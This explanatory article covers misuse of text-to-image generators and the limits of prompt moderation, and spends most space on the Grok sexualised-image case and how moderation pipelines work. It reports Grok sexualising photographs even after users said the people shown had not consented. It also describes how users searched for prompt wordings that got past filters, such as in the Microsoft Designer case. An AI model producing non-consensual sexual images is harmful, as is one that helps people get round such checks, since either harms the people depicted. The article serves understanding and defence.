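# Misuse of text-to-image generators and the limits of prompt moderation

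## Image generators, forbidden images and the routes by which they are made

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces an image from a written description. Most current generators also edit pictures that the user uploads. The first appeared in the mid-2010s. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion began to produce images close in quality to photographs and human drawings, and they quickly became popular. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with its tools alone.

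Some people use text-to-image generators to make disallowed images, which are pictures forbidden by law, by the generator's provider, or by both. Providers try to prevent this mainly through prompt moderation and output moderation. Prompt moderation is any check that blocks, refuses or rewrites the prompt (the user's text and any uploaded picture) before the generator makes an image. Output moderation is a check on the finished image before the user sees it. Prompt moderation can prevent harm by stopping a picture from being made, but it has to judge the picture from a description that leaves out much of what the generator will produce.

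### How a generator turns text into a picture

Most generators rely on diffusion, a method that makes images by removing noise. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how engineers gradually add random noise to a real image and train a neural network to predict the noise in the result. Because the network can predict noise, it can also remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure random noise, and the network removes the noise over many small steps until an image remains.

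The prompt steers the cleaning. A text encoder, itself a language network, converts the words into lists of numbers, and the denoising network draws on those numbers at every step. Stable Diffusion also saves work by denoising a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. To hold the result closer to the text, programs commonly add what *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) describes as classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

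guided prediction = prediction without text + w × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

A larger w gives pictures that match the words more faithfully and vary less among themselves.

The details have changed since 2022. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, another widely used model, learn a straighter path from noise to image, which in principle takes fewer steps, as *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) explains. Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaces the older text encoder with a large language model, a trend that *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) notes across the field.

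A bigger change is that image generation has moved inside chat models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the DALL-E series, which used diffusion, with GPT-4o's image generator, which is autoregressive. GPT-4o builds the picture from tokens, small coded pieces, and predicts each one from those before it, much as it writes a sentence. Some of the designs that *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) surveys are hybrids, in which the model writes text token by token while a diffusion component produces the image.

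For moderation, the chat setting matters more than the choice of method. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a model that accepts up to a million tokens of text and images and outputs both, so the request may be a long conversation with documents attached. A model may also add much that the user never wrote. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that uses web search and reasoning to turn a basic prompt into a researched picture.

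The same prompt can produce many different images. A diffusion model starts each run from fresh random noise, and *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) identifies the prompt and the random seed that generates this noise as the main sources of variation between images. The noise strongly influences colours and poses whatever the prompt is about, according to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). The output of autoregressive models also varies, because they usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates. When OpenAI ran prompts such as "a doctor" 20 times each through GPT-4o's generator, 46% of the prompts about a single person produced more than one gender, and 85% produced more than one racial category.

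A check that reads only the prompt can miss disallowed images because the same prompt can produce different images each time it is run. If an acceptable prompt has a 1% chance of producing a disallowed image on each run, someone who runs it a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The prompt passes the check every time because its wording doesn't change.

Editing makes moderation harder still because the uploaded picture is part of the request. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who uploads a violent image and asks the system to improve its quality. The instruction itself is unobjectionable, so a filter that reads only text would not catch the request. Editing also lets users make images of private individuals, such as a neighbour, by supplying a single photograph of a face the generator could not otherwise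 reproduce. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it allowed edits to photographs of adults but barred edits to photorealistic pictures of children.

### Hosted services and open-weight models

Whether any check applies depends on where the model runs. A hosted service runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect prompts, uploads and results, keep records and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers fixed in training, anyone can download. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is the best-known example. The developers may include a safety filter, but users run the model on their own machines and can leave the filter out. They can also train the model further on pictures of their choosing and share the altered version.

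Yang and colleagues tested one image-editing model, Alibaba's Qwen, both as a downloaded copy and as a hosted service. They paired 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine instructions each, which made 5,940 requests. The downloaded copy carried out every request. The hosted version never gave a written refusal, but about 6.8% of requests ended in persistent error messages, which the researchers count as blocks. The errors were concentrated on sexual material and stopped 61.9% of the requests that involved an unsafe sexual picture. The only protection in this case therefore came from the hosting layer, and it was limited. The researchers estimate that the whole local run cost about $85 on two rented data-centre processors, compared with $178 for the hosted service.

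A hosted image generator is not necessarily well moderated. Anyone can put an open-weight model behind a website with whatever checks they choose, and some sites exist to sell AI-made pornography.

### What is forbidden, and by whom

Disallowed images include sexual images of real people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material. Some of the non-consensual images are "deepfakes", which place a recognisable person in a scene that never took place. Law and policy agree most closely on child sexual abuse material. Making or possessing it is a crime in most countries, in many of them even if no real child appears. Providers also report it to the authorities. OpenAI, for example, checks uploads against known abuse images, reports confirmed matches to the US clearinghouse for such cases and bans the account.

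Other classes of forbidden images are defined by what the picture shows or promotes, and include gore, hateful and extremist propaganda, and images that encourage self-harm. Much of this is legal in many countries, but providers prohibit it.

A third sort of harm arises when people believe a picture or act on it. The most familiar examples are false depictions of real events. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* warns that greater realism would, without safeguards, allow more convincing fakes of real people, places and events. Instructions drawn as pictures are a newer worry, which grew as generators became better at rendering dense text and diagrams. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to get it to draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to review the results. The expert judged a limited number accurate enough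 to be potentially helpful. OpenAI then applied the safeguards it reserves for models with high capability in biology.

Providers prohibit different kinds of content. Yang and colleagues compared the written policies of OpenAI and Google with the terms they found for Qwen, across eleven classes. All three prohibit hateful, violent and sexual content, but only OpenAI and Google address self-harm, and only OpenAI addresses political images. Researchers who build tests also add their own classes. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues drew six classes, including copyright infringement and political sensitivity, from the policies of seven platforms and companies. A prompt for the Disney character Elsa therefore counts as risky in their set, as does a prompt for explicit pornography, so an overall failure rate depends on which classes a test includes.

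Companies also change their policies when the law has not changed. OpenAI tried to block all images of public figures in its DALL-E series. In March 2025 it began to allow images of adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and let those people opt out. It cited satire, history and education as reasons.

Whether an image is forbidden can depend on policy and context. Suppose someone makes a harmless request for a photorealistic picture of a street after an air raid, with wounded people in it. OpenAI's 2022 content policy, from which Yang and colleagues take their definitions, covered "violent acts and the suffering or humiliation of others", which includes this picture. The 2025 rules generally permit violence in artistic, creative or fictional settings, and aim to stop photorealistic graphic violence "in certain contexts", so a novelist who wants the picture for a cover might now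 get it. If somebody later posts the same file with the name of a real city and yesterday's date, it becomes a false depiction of a real event, although the request was the same.

A labelled drawing that teaches women to examine their breasts for lumps shows nudity and concerns the diagnosis of disease, so it touches two of the classes in the 2022 policy. Google DeepMind lists sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts medical consensus among the things its models should not produce. Under that wording, the drawing looks acceptable if it is correct but not if it has a dangerous label. To tell the two versions apart, a check has to read the label and apply some medical knowledge.

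OpenAI concedes that no such reading can detect all abuse. For example, a picture can bully someone in a way that only the recipient would understand.

### Four routes to a disallowed image

People arrive at disallowed images by different routes, and prompt moderation bears on each of them differently.

**The plain request.** The user openly asks for an image and gets it, because the provider has no rule against it or does not enforce the rule it has. This is how users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, got sexualised versions of photographs of real women. The Qwen test also points to weak enforcement. The service's terms prohibit hateful, violent and sexual content, yet the hosted version blocked only 7.2% of the instructions that openly asked for a harmful edit. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether the service returned a picture, so some of those edits may have been harmless.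 Even so, an ordinary filter would stop most requests of this kind, and those that succeed usually do so because of a decision the provider made about the product.

**The innocent request.** A generator can produce a forbidden image when the user has asked for nothing forbidden, because of an ambiguous phrase or an unlucky run. Zhang and colleagues looked at older collections of test prompts, including one of 4,703 prompts gathered from a public website. About a third of the images made from those prompts were risky. They attribute this mainly to unclear wording and the randomness of the models, because the older prompts are far harder for a language model to predict than their own polished ones. This is decent evidence that vague wording can lead to a harmful image, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary users encounter one, since odd wording does not reveal what the writer hoped to see.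 Such prompts contain little that a prompt filter could detect, so catching these images depends on output moderation.

A **searched prompt** is found by trial and error. After being refused a disallowed image, the user tries variants by hand or by program until one passes the checks and produces the image. The final prompt may look as mild as an innocent request. Only the earlier attempts distinguish the two, and a filter that checks one prompt at a time doesn't take them into account. The user also learns something from each refusal about what the service blocks. How well this method works depends on both the quality of the filter and the number of attempts the service allows.

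Users can run an open-weight model on a machine they control, where nobody else checks the prompt or the image, so a plain request is enough. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a test of five open models, some of them community versions altered to get round content restrictions. The researchers turned ordinary news captions into unsafe prompts and had people rate 1,500 of the resulting images. In that test, 89.2% of the gore prompts and 47.6% of the sexually explicit ones produced harmful images. Better prompt moderation at OpenAI or Google does not affect images made this way.

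It is often hard to tell how a harmful image was made. OpenAI attaches provenance data and an invisible watermark to the images its service makes, but images generated on a private computer may have neither, and an unmarked image could have come from many places. A count of harmful images in circulation therefore includes both images that moderation failed to stop and images that never went through moderation.

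## What people have made: records of misuse

Most harmful images reach the public without the request that produced them. The pictures Grok made on X in the winter of 2025–26 are an exception. Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked Grok's account in public replies to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results underneath. Outsiders could therefore read the requests as well as count the images, and see which of the four routes most requests used.

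### The Grok case

Grok began generating images in August 2024, and by May 2025 some users were asking it to digitally undress women. In December 2025 xAI gave image generation and editing to every user, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Anyone could then reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to replace the person's clothes with a bikini.

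On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days that began with it. Some of the women in the pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users. Requests included sexual poses, blood and bruises. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported that users had sexualised her photographs, including one of her as a child.

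X tightened the rules in steps. On 8 January it limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying users, although others could still use X's editing button or the separate Grok app and website. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the public account to make pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still let users make sexual images in private. In March xAI limited image-making there to subscribers too.

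These limits did not end the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still sexualised pictures of people after users told it the subjects had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's website. Pictures still online in June may date from before the January limits, so Wired's finding is better evidence of a failure to remove images than of a failure to refuse requests. But Clubic also reports that guides to getting round the limits were circulating openly.

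### How many images, and of what

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, and is reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It judged 12,995 of them (65%) to be sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million in 11 days. It judged that 101 images in the sample (0.5%) were sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000.

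Sampling error is a minor problem here. With a sample of 20,000 images, the 65% figure is unlikely to be off by more than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini fits that description. CCDH did not examine the prompts or whether the people shown had consented, so its total combines edited photographs of real women with invented characters and pictures that people made of themselves. The total is a sound estimate of how much sexualised imagery Grok posted, but it does not measure the number of victims.

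Conger and colleagues used a narrower definition. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify the images as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million in nine days, were probably sexualised images of women. This doesn't contradict CCDH's higher figure. Theirs is lower partly because it leaves out men and children and covers two fewer days, and partly because they chose a cautious method.

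A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), started earlier. The Paris non-profit analysed about 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests from the last week of December. Using Google's Gemini model, it classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share, but it includes every picture of a young person, whatever they were wearing. The full report, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, also documents extremist propaganda, including Nazi and Islamic State material.

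| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December – 1 January | about 20,000 | people in minimal clothing | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December – 8 January | 525,000, from 1–7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 | sexualised images of anyone, swimwear included | 65%, or about 3 million |

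Such figures change as people repeat them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it covers sexualised pictures of apparent children, some of which may not meet the legal definition. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives another researcher's finding as 6,700 sexually suggestive images in a day, while Bloomberg reported 6,700 an hour. The hourly figure is more plausible, since CCDH's total works out at more than 11,000 an hour.

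All three counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Wired reported in January that the material people were making on Grok's app and website was far more graphic. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items from the app and website and found that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual acts. Those items were not a random sample, so that share may not hold for everything users made in private.

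### Did users have to get round the safeguards?

X and its critics disagree about how these images came about. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, X replied that the people responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". If that were true of most of the images, the Grok case would be an example of searched prompts. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies stripped out standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity, which would mean that users only had to ask for the images.

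The requests mostly support Jones. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and The Guardian reports that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Reuters watched the requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. Those are attempts, not finished pictures, but the users openly stated what they wanted.

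On 14 January, X said it would no longer allow requests for real people in bikinis, which also implied that it had allowed them until then and that users had not needed to circumvent a rule. Staffing may also have played a part. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

X's explanation may still be true of some images. Its statement was about explicit pictures of minors and real people, while the large counts include many pictures of women in swimwear or underwear. The Trinity researcher also found users coaching one another on prompts and suggesting variations, which is a form of searching. Nobody has published the number of attempts behind each image, so the share of prompts found by searching is unknown.

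Even so, the largest documented case of misuse came mainly through plain requests, so it is weak evidence of how well a good prompt filter withstands a determined user. It does suggest that ordinary refusals would have prevented most of the harm, since Grok ignored most requests for bikinis once X had forbidden them. The guides that circulated in June suggest that some of the remaining users had by then begun to look for ways around the restrictions.

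### Lawsuits and regulators

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026. All three restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the company added or promised safeguards. Irish police had 244 investigations open by early March, about half of them into child sexual abuse material. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

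Britain and the European Union have taken longer. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its new limits (Ofcom, 2026). In February, Ofcom announced that its own researchers would audit X and Grok using test accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks such cases. When Ofcom gave an update on 14 October, it had reached the stage of deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content but had not yet ruled, according to The News International.

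The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found no assessment of Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok, either as part of X or as a related system.

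In the United States, St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026, and three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over sexual images that a Grok user had made from their photographs. Baltimore sued later that month. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits against several Musk companies, including SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both states rely on consumer protection law and argue that the companies misled the public about how safe Grok was, so the quality of the moderation is at issue. Blair and Lewis (2026) report in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* that Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each violation.

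In July, xAI also sued a man who had used Grok to sexualise images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The suit fits X's position that users are to blame. SpaceX has nonetheless told investors that Grok exposes it to legal risks of more than €460 million, by Clubic's conversion.

### Two earlier cases that did involve searching

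In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post drew more than 45 million views in the about 17 hours before X removed it, and X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. The news site 404 Media traced such images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator. Designer already had a filter that blocked some requests for celebrities, so members tried other wordings and shared the ones that worked.

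Here a group followed the searched-prompt route by hand. Each member benefited from the others' attempts, so a limit on tries per account would have slowed them less than it would have slowed one person working alone. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images, but it strengthened its filters, and 404 Media soon reported that the loophole had closed. By then people had copied the pictures widely, and no change to Designer could affect those copies.

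In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil suit in federal court in Virginia against ten unidentified people. It alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, which included the DALL-E image generator, and had sold others access along with software for bypassing the content checks. In February 2025 it named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, people used the service to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

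The resale scheme also used the searched-prompt route, although buyers could leave the searching to the software. The stolen credentials also made account closures less effective as a safeguard. Closing an account for abuse normally shuts out the abuser, but here it would have shut out an innocent paying customer. These are one party's allegations, and Microsoft did not publish a count of the images, so the case is evidence that a market for such access existed, but not of its size.

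### False pictures of events and people

On 22 May 2023, a picture that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter (now X). The local fire department denied that anything had happened, but US share prices dipped briefly. The picture was probably AI-generated, though nobody has established which generator produced it. If it came from a hosted service, a prompt for smoke beside an office building might have been enough to produce it, because the deception lay mostly in the caption.

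Fraud raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports findings of 3 December on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. The Commission found that millions of scam advertisements drew billions of views in the EU, but those totals include scams that didn't use AI.

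The Commission's announcement doesn't identify the generators used. Scammers may not have needed to evade moderation to make many of the pictures. OpenAI, for one, permits images of adult public figures, and scammers can add the false quotation and the payment link afterwards.

### What the hotlines count

Statistics on AI and child sexual abuse come mostly from two hotlines that measure different things. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation. Each report records a company's suspicion and may contain many files or only a conversation. It need not involve a new picture. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, view the material and decide whether it breaks UK law, so the IWF's figures are much smaller and much more reliable.

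The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than 21.3 million reports in 2025, 1.5 million of them linked to generative AI, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC Reports Surge in Child Exploitation Linked to AI*. In 2024, it counted about 67,000 AI-linked reports. Grassley (2026), a letter to NCMEC from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, cites NCMEC's figure for the first half of 2025, which was 440,419.

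This is a twentyfold rise in one year, but much of it probably has little to do with people making images. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the great majority of the AI-related reports for 2025, after checking data collected to train its models. Material found this way probably consists largely of abuse images that were already on the web, and it counts as AI-related because a company was about to train a model on it.

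The category is broad in other ways. In a June letter, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC to divide the reports with a "generative AI nexus" into online enticement, abuse material and trafficking. It also asked how many contained "content, chats, or imagery" that referred to a generative AI technology. Until NCMEC publishes such a breakdown, the 1.5 million figure cannot be used as a count of AI-made images.

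Totals also depend on how companies report. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* attributes 81% of the 2025 reports to eight companies, including Meta, TikTok, Amazon's AI services and xAI. The committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* attributes more than 135,000 reports to xAI in 2025 and more than 127,000 in the first part of 2026. The increase could come from more abuse, better detection or both.

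According to Harrison Dupré, NCMEC complained that more than 90% of xAI's reports lacked the information police needed to act on them. xAI replied in a letter to Grassley that by 10 January 2026 it had resubmitted fuller reports on 28,255 users, and that every report since the start of the year had included the missing details.

The IWF confirmed 245 reports of AI-made child sexual abuse material in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. These reports led to 7,644 images and a few videos, because one web address can hold hundreds of files. In 2025 the IWF counted 3,440 AI-made videos, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts viewed each of these files, so the rise is far better evidence of new AI-made material than NCMEC's total. The count is still a minimum, because analysts see only what they find or what others report to them, and they may mistake the most realistic images for photographs.

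Neither hotline's totals show which generator made an image. Evidence about offenders points largely to open-weight models. After studying a dark-web forum, the IWF warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. People have also misused hosted services. Indicator reports that the IWF found people had used the Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

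### The laws that followed

The US Take It Down Act came before the Grok case. President Trump signed it in May 2025, after a campaign by teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image once the victim asks. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for such requests. The Act deals with publication, so it does not require generators to refuse any prompts.

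Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024, and an Act of 2025 extended the criminal law to making or requesting one. That part of the Act was not yet in force when the Grok images appeared. On 12 January 2026 the British government announced that it would bring it into force within the week and that it also planned to ban nudification apps. In September Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

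These laws are easier to apply to users and platforms than to the company behind the generator. In February 2026, Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act covers AI chatbots only in part. Ofcom could investigate X for the pictures Grok posted there, but not xAI for pictures people made in the standalone Grok service.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, under an amendment to the AI Act that came into force in July. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule, because the Digital Services Act already required X to deal with the risks Grok created and the Commission has yet to enforce it. That objection is strong for X, but the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms. The requirement doesn't cover a small website that charges by the picture to undress people in photographs, which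 is the kind of business the new ban targets.

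## How a request is checked before an image is made

Before a hosted service can refuse a request, as X began to do with bikini edits in January 2026, it has to recognise it as one to refuse. OpenAI has described how it does this in system cards, the safety documents it publishes alongside its models, for DALL·E 3 in 2023, GPT-4o's image generator in 2025 and the ChatGPT Images models in 2026. In every version, the request goes through several checks in a row, and any of them can stop it.

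### The path of one request

Suppose an editor at a medical publisher uploads a photograph of an empty operating theatre. She asks ChatGPT to turn it into a realistic picture of open-heart surgery for a nursing textbook, with the patient's chest bare and blood on the surgeon's gloves. The request is harmless, but a filter could easily misclassify it as sexual or violent because it mentions bare skin and blood.

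The chat model reads the request first. Its developers have trained it to decline certain requests, which it can do by not calling the image generator. It can base its decision on the whole conversation, including anything the editor wrote earlier about her textbook.

If the chat model calls the generator, a separate check compares the request with the provider's policy. OpenAI explained at launch that GPT-4o's system used text and image classifiers for this check, and that they could block the generator even after the chat model had agreed to the request.

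OpenAI also checks uploaded pictures. It compares each one with known child abuse images and runs a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued yet. For GPT-4o, OpenAI added a program that sorts uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. A picture that shows both an adult and a child goes in the child group. The editor's picture of an empty room should pass all of these checks.

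A harmless upload and a harmless prompt can make a harmful request when combined. For example, a photograph of a colleague and an instruction to add handcuffs produce a false picture of an arrest. OpenAI says that, for ChatGPT Images 2.5, it analyzes uploaded images and the prompt together to catch malicious edits of this kind.

The generator then makes the picture, and a final check can block it before the editor sees it, even if the request passed every earlier stage. *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, concerns a request for two women in leotards leading a televised aerobics class. The error message gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the service had accepted the prompt and then blocked the finished picture.

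### When the service rewrites the request

The service may also change the request before it reaches the generator. With DALL·E 3, the chat model wrote the prompt that the generator received, adding detail to vague requests to get better pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company also used this step to enforce its rules. The chat model replaced the names of public figures with general descriptions, so Kim Jong-un became "a political leader" and LeBron James became "a professional basketball player". It also described branded objects in generic terms and added details such as ethnicity to people the user had not described.

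Rewriting a prompt lets a service return an image instead of a refusal, but the image may not be what the user asked for. One of OpenAI's test prompts was about tiny potato kings in a potato kingdom, and the rewritten version added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the crowd. In another case, adding the word "Japanese" changed both the man in the picture and the park behind him. If a rewriter took the blood out of the textbook picture, the editor would get a picture of an unrealistically clean operation and might not know why.

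A second pass by a language model could have made the rewriting more reliable. OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines on describing people, and the score rose from 64.0 to 75.3 with a second pass by GPT-4, and to 77.1 with one by a smaller model trained for the task. OpenAI launched without a second pass, citing speed as one reason.

Users can't always see or predict the new wording. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for developers who use DALL·E 3 through Azure, says that the service rewrites every prompt and can rewrite the same prompt differently each time. Microsoft does return the rewritten prompt to the developer.

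Translation is another form of rewriting. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, the chat model was told to translate every request into English before doing anything else. This helps a provider whose later checks work best in English, but a mistranslated word can change the picture or make a harmless request look like a forbidden one.

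Newer models can turn a request for forbidden content into a safe one while they plan the picture. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to do this instead of carrying out the request as written.

### Word lists

The simplest way to check a prompt is to search it for forbidden words and phrases. If the program finds one, it blocks the request or deletes it from the prompt. The search takes almost no computing time, and the provider can always tell which entry caused a refusal. OpenAI kept such lists for DALL·E 3 in several categories, based on its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks, and results from early users.

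Lists work better for names than for most other things, because a name usually refers to one person. During an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests, found about 3,500 images containing public figures, and then extended its list of names. But the early model sometimes drew public figures whom the user had not named, which a list of names cannot catch.

A list matches words without considering the rest of the sentence. An entry for "blood" would block the textbook picture, a poster for a blood drive and a recipe card for blood orange cake. An entry for "naked" would miss the editor's request because she wrote "bare". Lists therefore tend to block medical, historical and educational requests, as well as people who share a name with a celebrity. The provider can remove the entries that cause the most trouble, but the list then catches fewer of the requests it is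 meant to stop.

### Trained text classifiers

A trained classifier scores the prompt as a whole in each of several categories, such as violence or sexual content. To build one, engineers collect example texts, people label them as acceptable or not, and a neural network learns which patterns go with which label. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier like this, which accepts text and images. Each developer decides what to do with the scores.

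A small classifier adds little delay, but much of its expense comes from labelling the training examples. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), on two language models for moderation, mentions classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples. The labels also determine which policy the classifier applies, so if the provider later decides to allow artistic violence, it needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier.

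Because the network learns from examples, it tends to block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the editor's prompt, "blood" and "bare" would raise the scores, while "surgeon" and "textbook" would lower them. Say the classifier gives her request 0.4 for graphic violence and 0.2 for sexual content. She gets her picture only if the provider's threshold for blocking each category is higher than her score.

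Developers complain about such mistakes. *DALL-E API*, another post on OpenAI's forum, gives "Angry teddy bears attack!" as an example of the sort of innocent prompt that the service refuses. The error message gave no reason, so the writer was guessing that the prompt check was to blame. The guess is plausible because the prompt uses violent wording, even though the picture would show toys.

To save labour when building a classifier for DALL·E 3's finished images, OpenAI first labelled pictures as unsafe whenever a text classifier had flagged their prompts. These labels were unreliable, partly because flagged prompts could still produce safe pictures. A text classifier can therefore flag a prompt for good reason and still block an acceptable picture.

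### The decision threshold

The decision threshold is the score at which a provider starts to block requests. Lowering it raises recall, the share of disallowed requests that the filter catches. It also raises the false positive rate, the share of permitted requests that the filter blocks. Raising recall while lowering the false positive rate requires a better classifier.

Disallowed requests are usually a small minority, so even a low false positive rate can mean many wrong refusals. Suppose a hypothetical service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 seek a disallowed image. With a low threshold, its classifier might catch 90% of those and wrongly block 2% of the rest, giving 900 correct refusals and 19,980 wrong ones. With a high threshold, it might catch 60% and wrongly block 0.1%, giving 600 correct refusals and 999 wrong ones. Real filters face the same trade-off. At OpenAI's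 scale of 4 billion images a week, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean roughly 4 million wrong refusals a week, if each image stands for one request.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the score p is an accurate probability that the request is disallowed. Call the harm of letting a disallowed request through H, and the cost of refusing a permitted one C. Blocking is the better choice when the expected harm of allowing the request is greater than the expected cost of refusing it:

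p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If letting a prohibited request through is 4 times as bad as refusing an acceptable one, the provider should block any request with at least a 20% probability of being prohibited. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 1%. A sensible provider therefore uses a much lower threshold for child sexual abuse material than for insulting caricatures. The editor's request, at 0.4 for violence, would be blocked at either the 20% or the 1% threshold but allowed at 50%, the threshold when both mistakes are equally bad.

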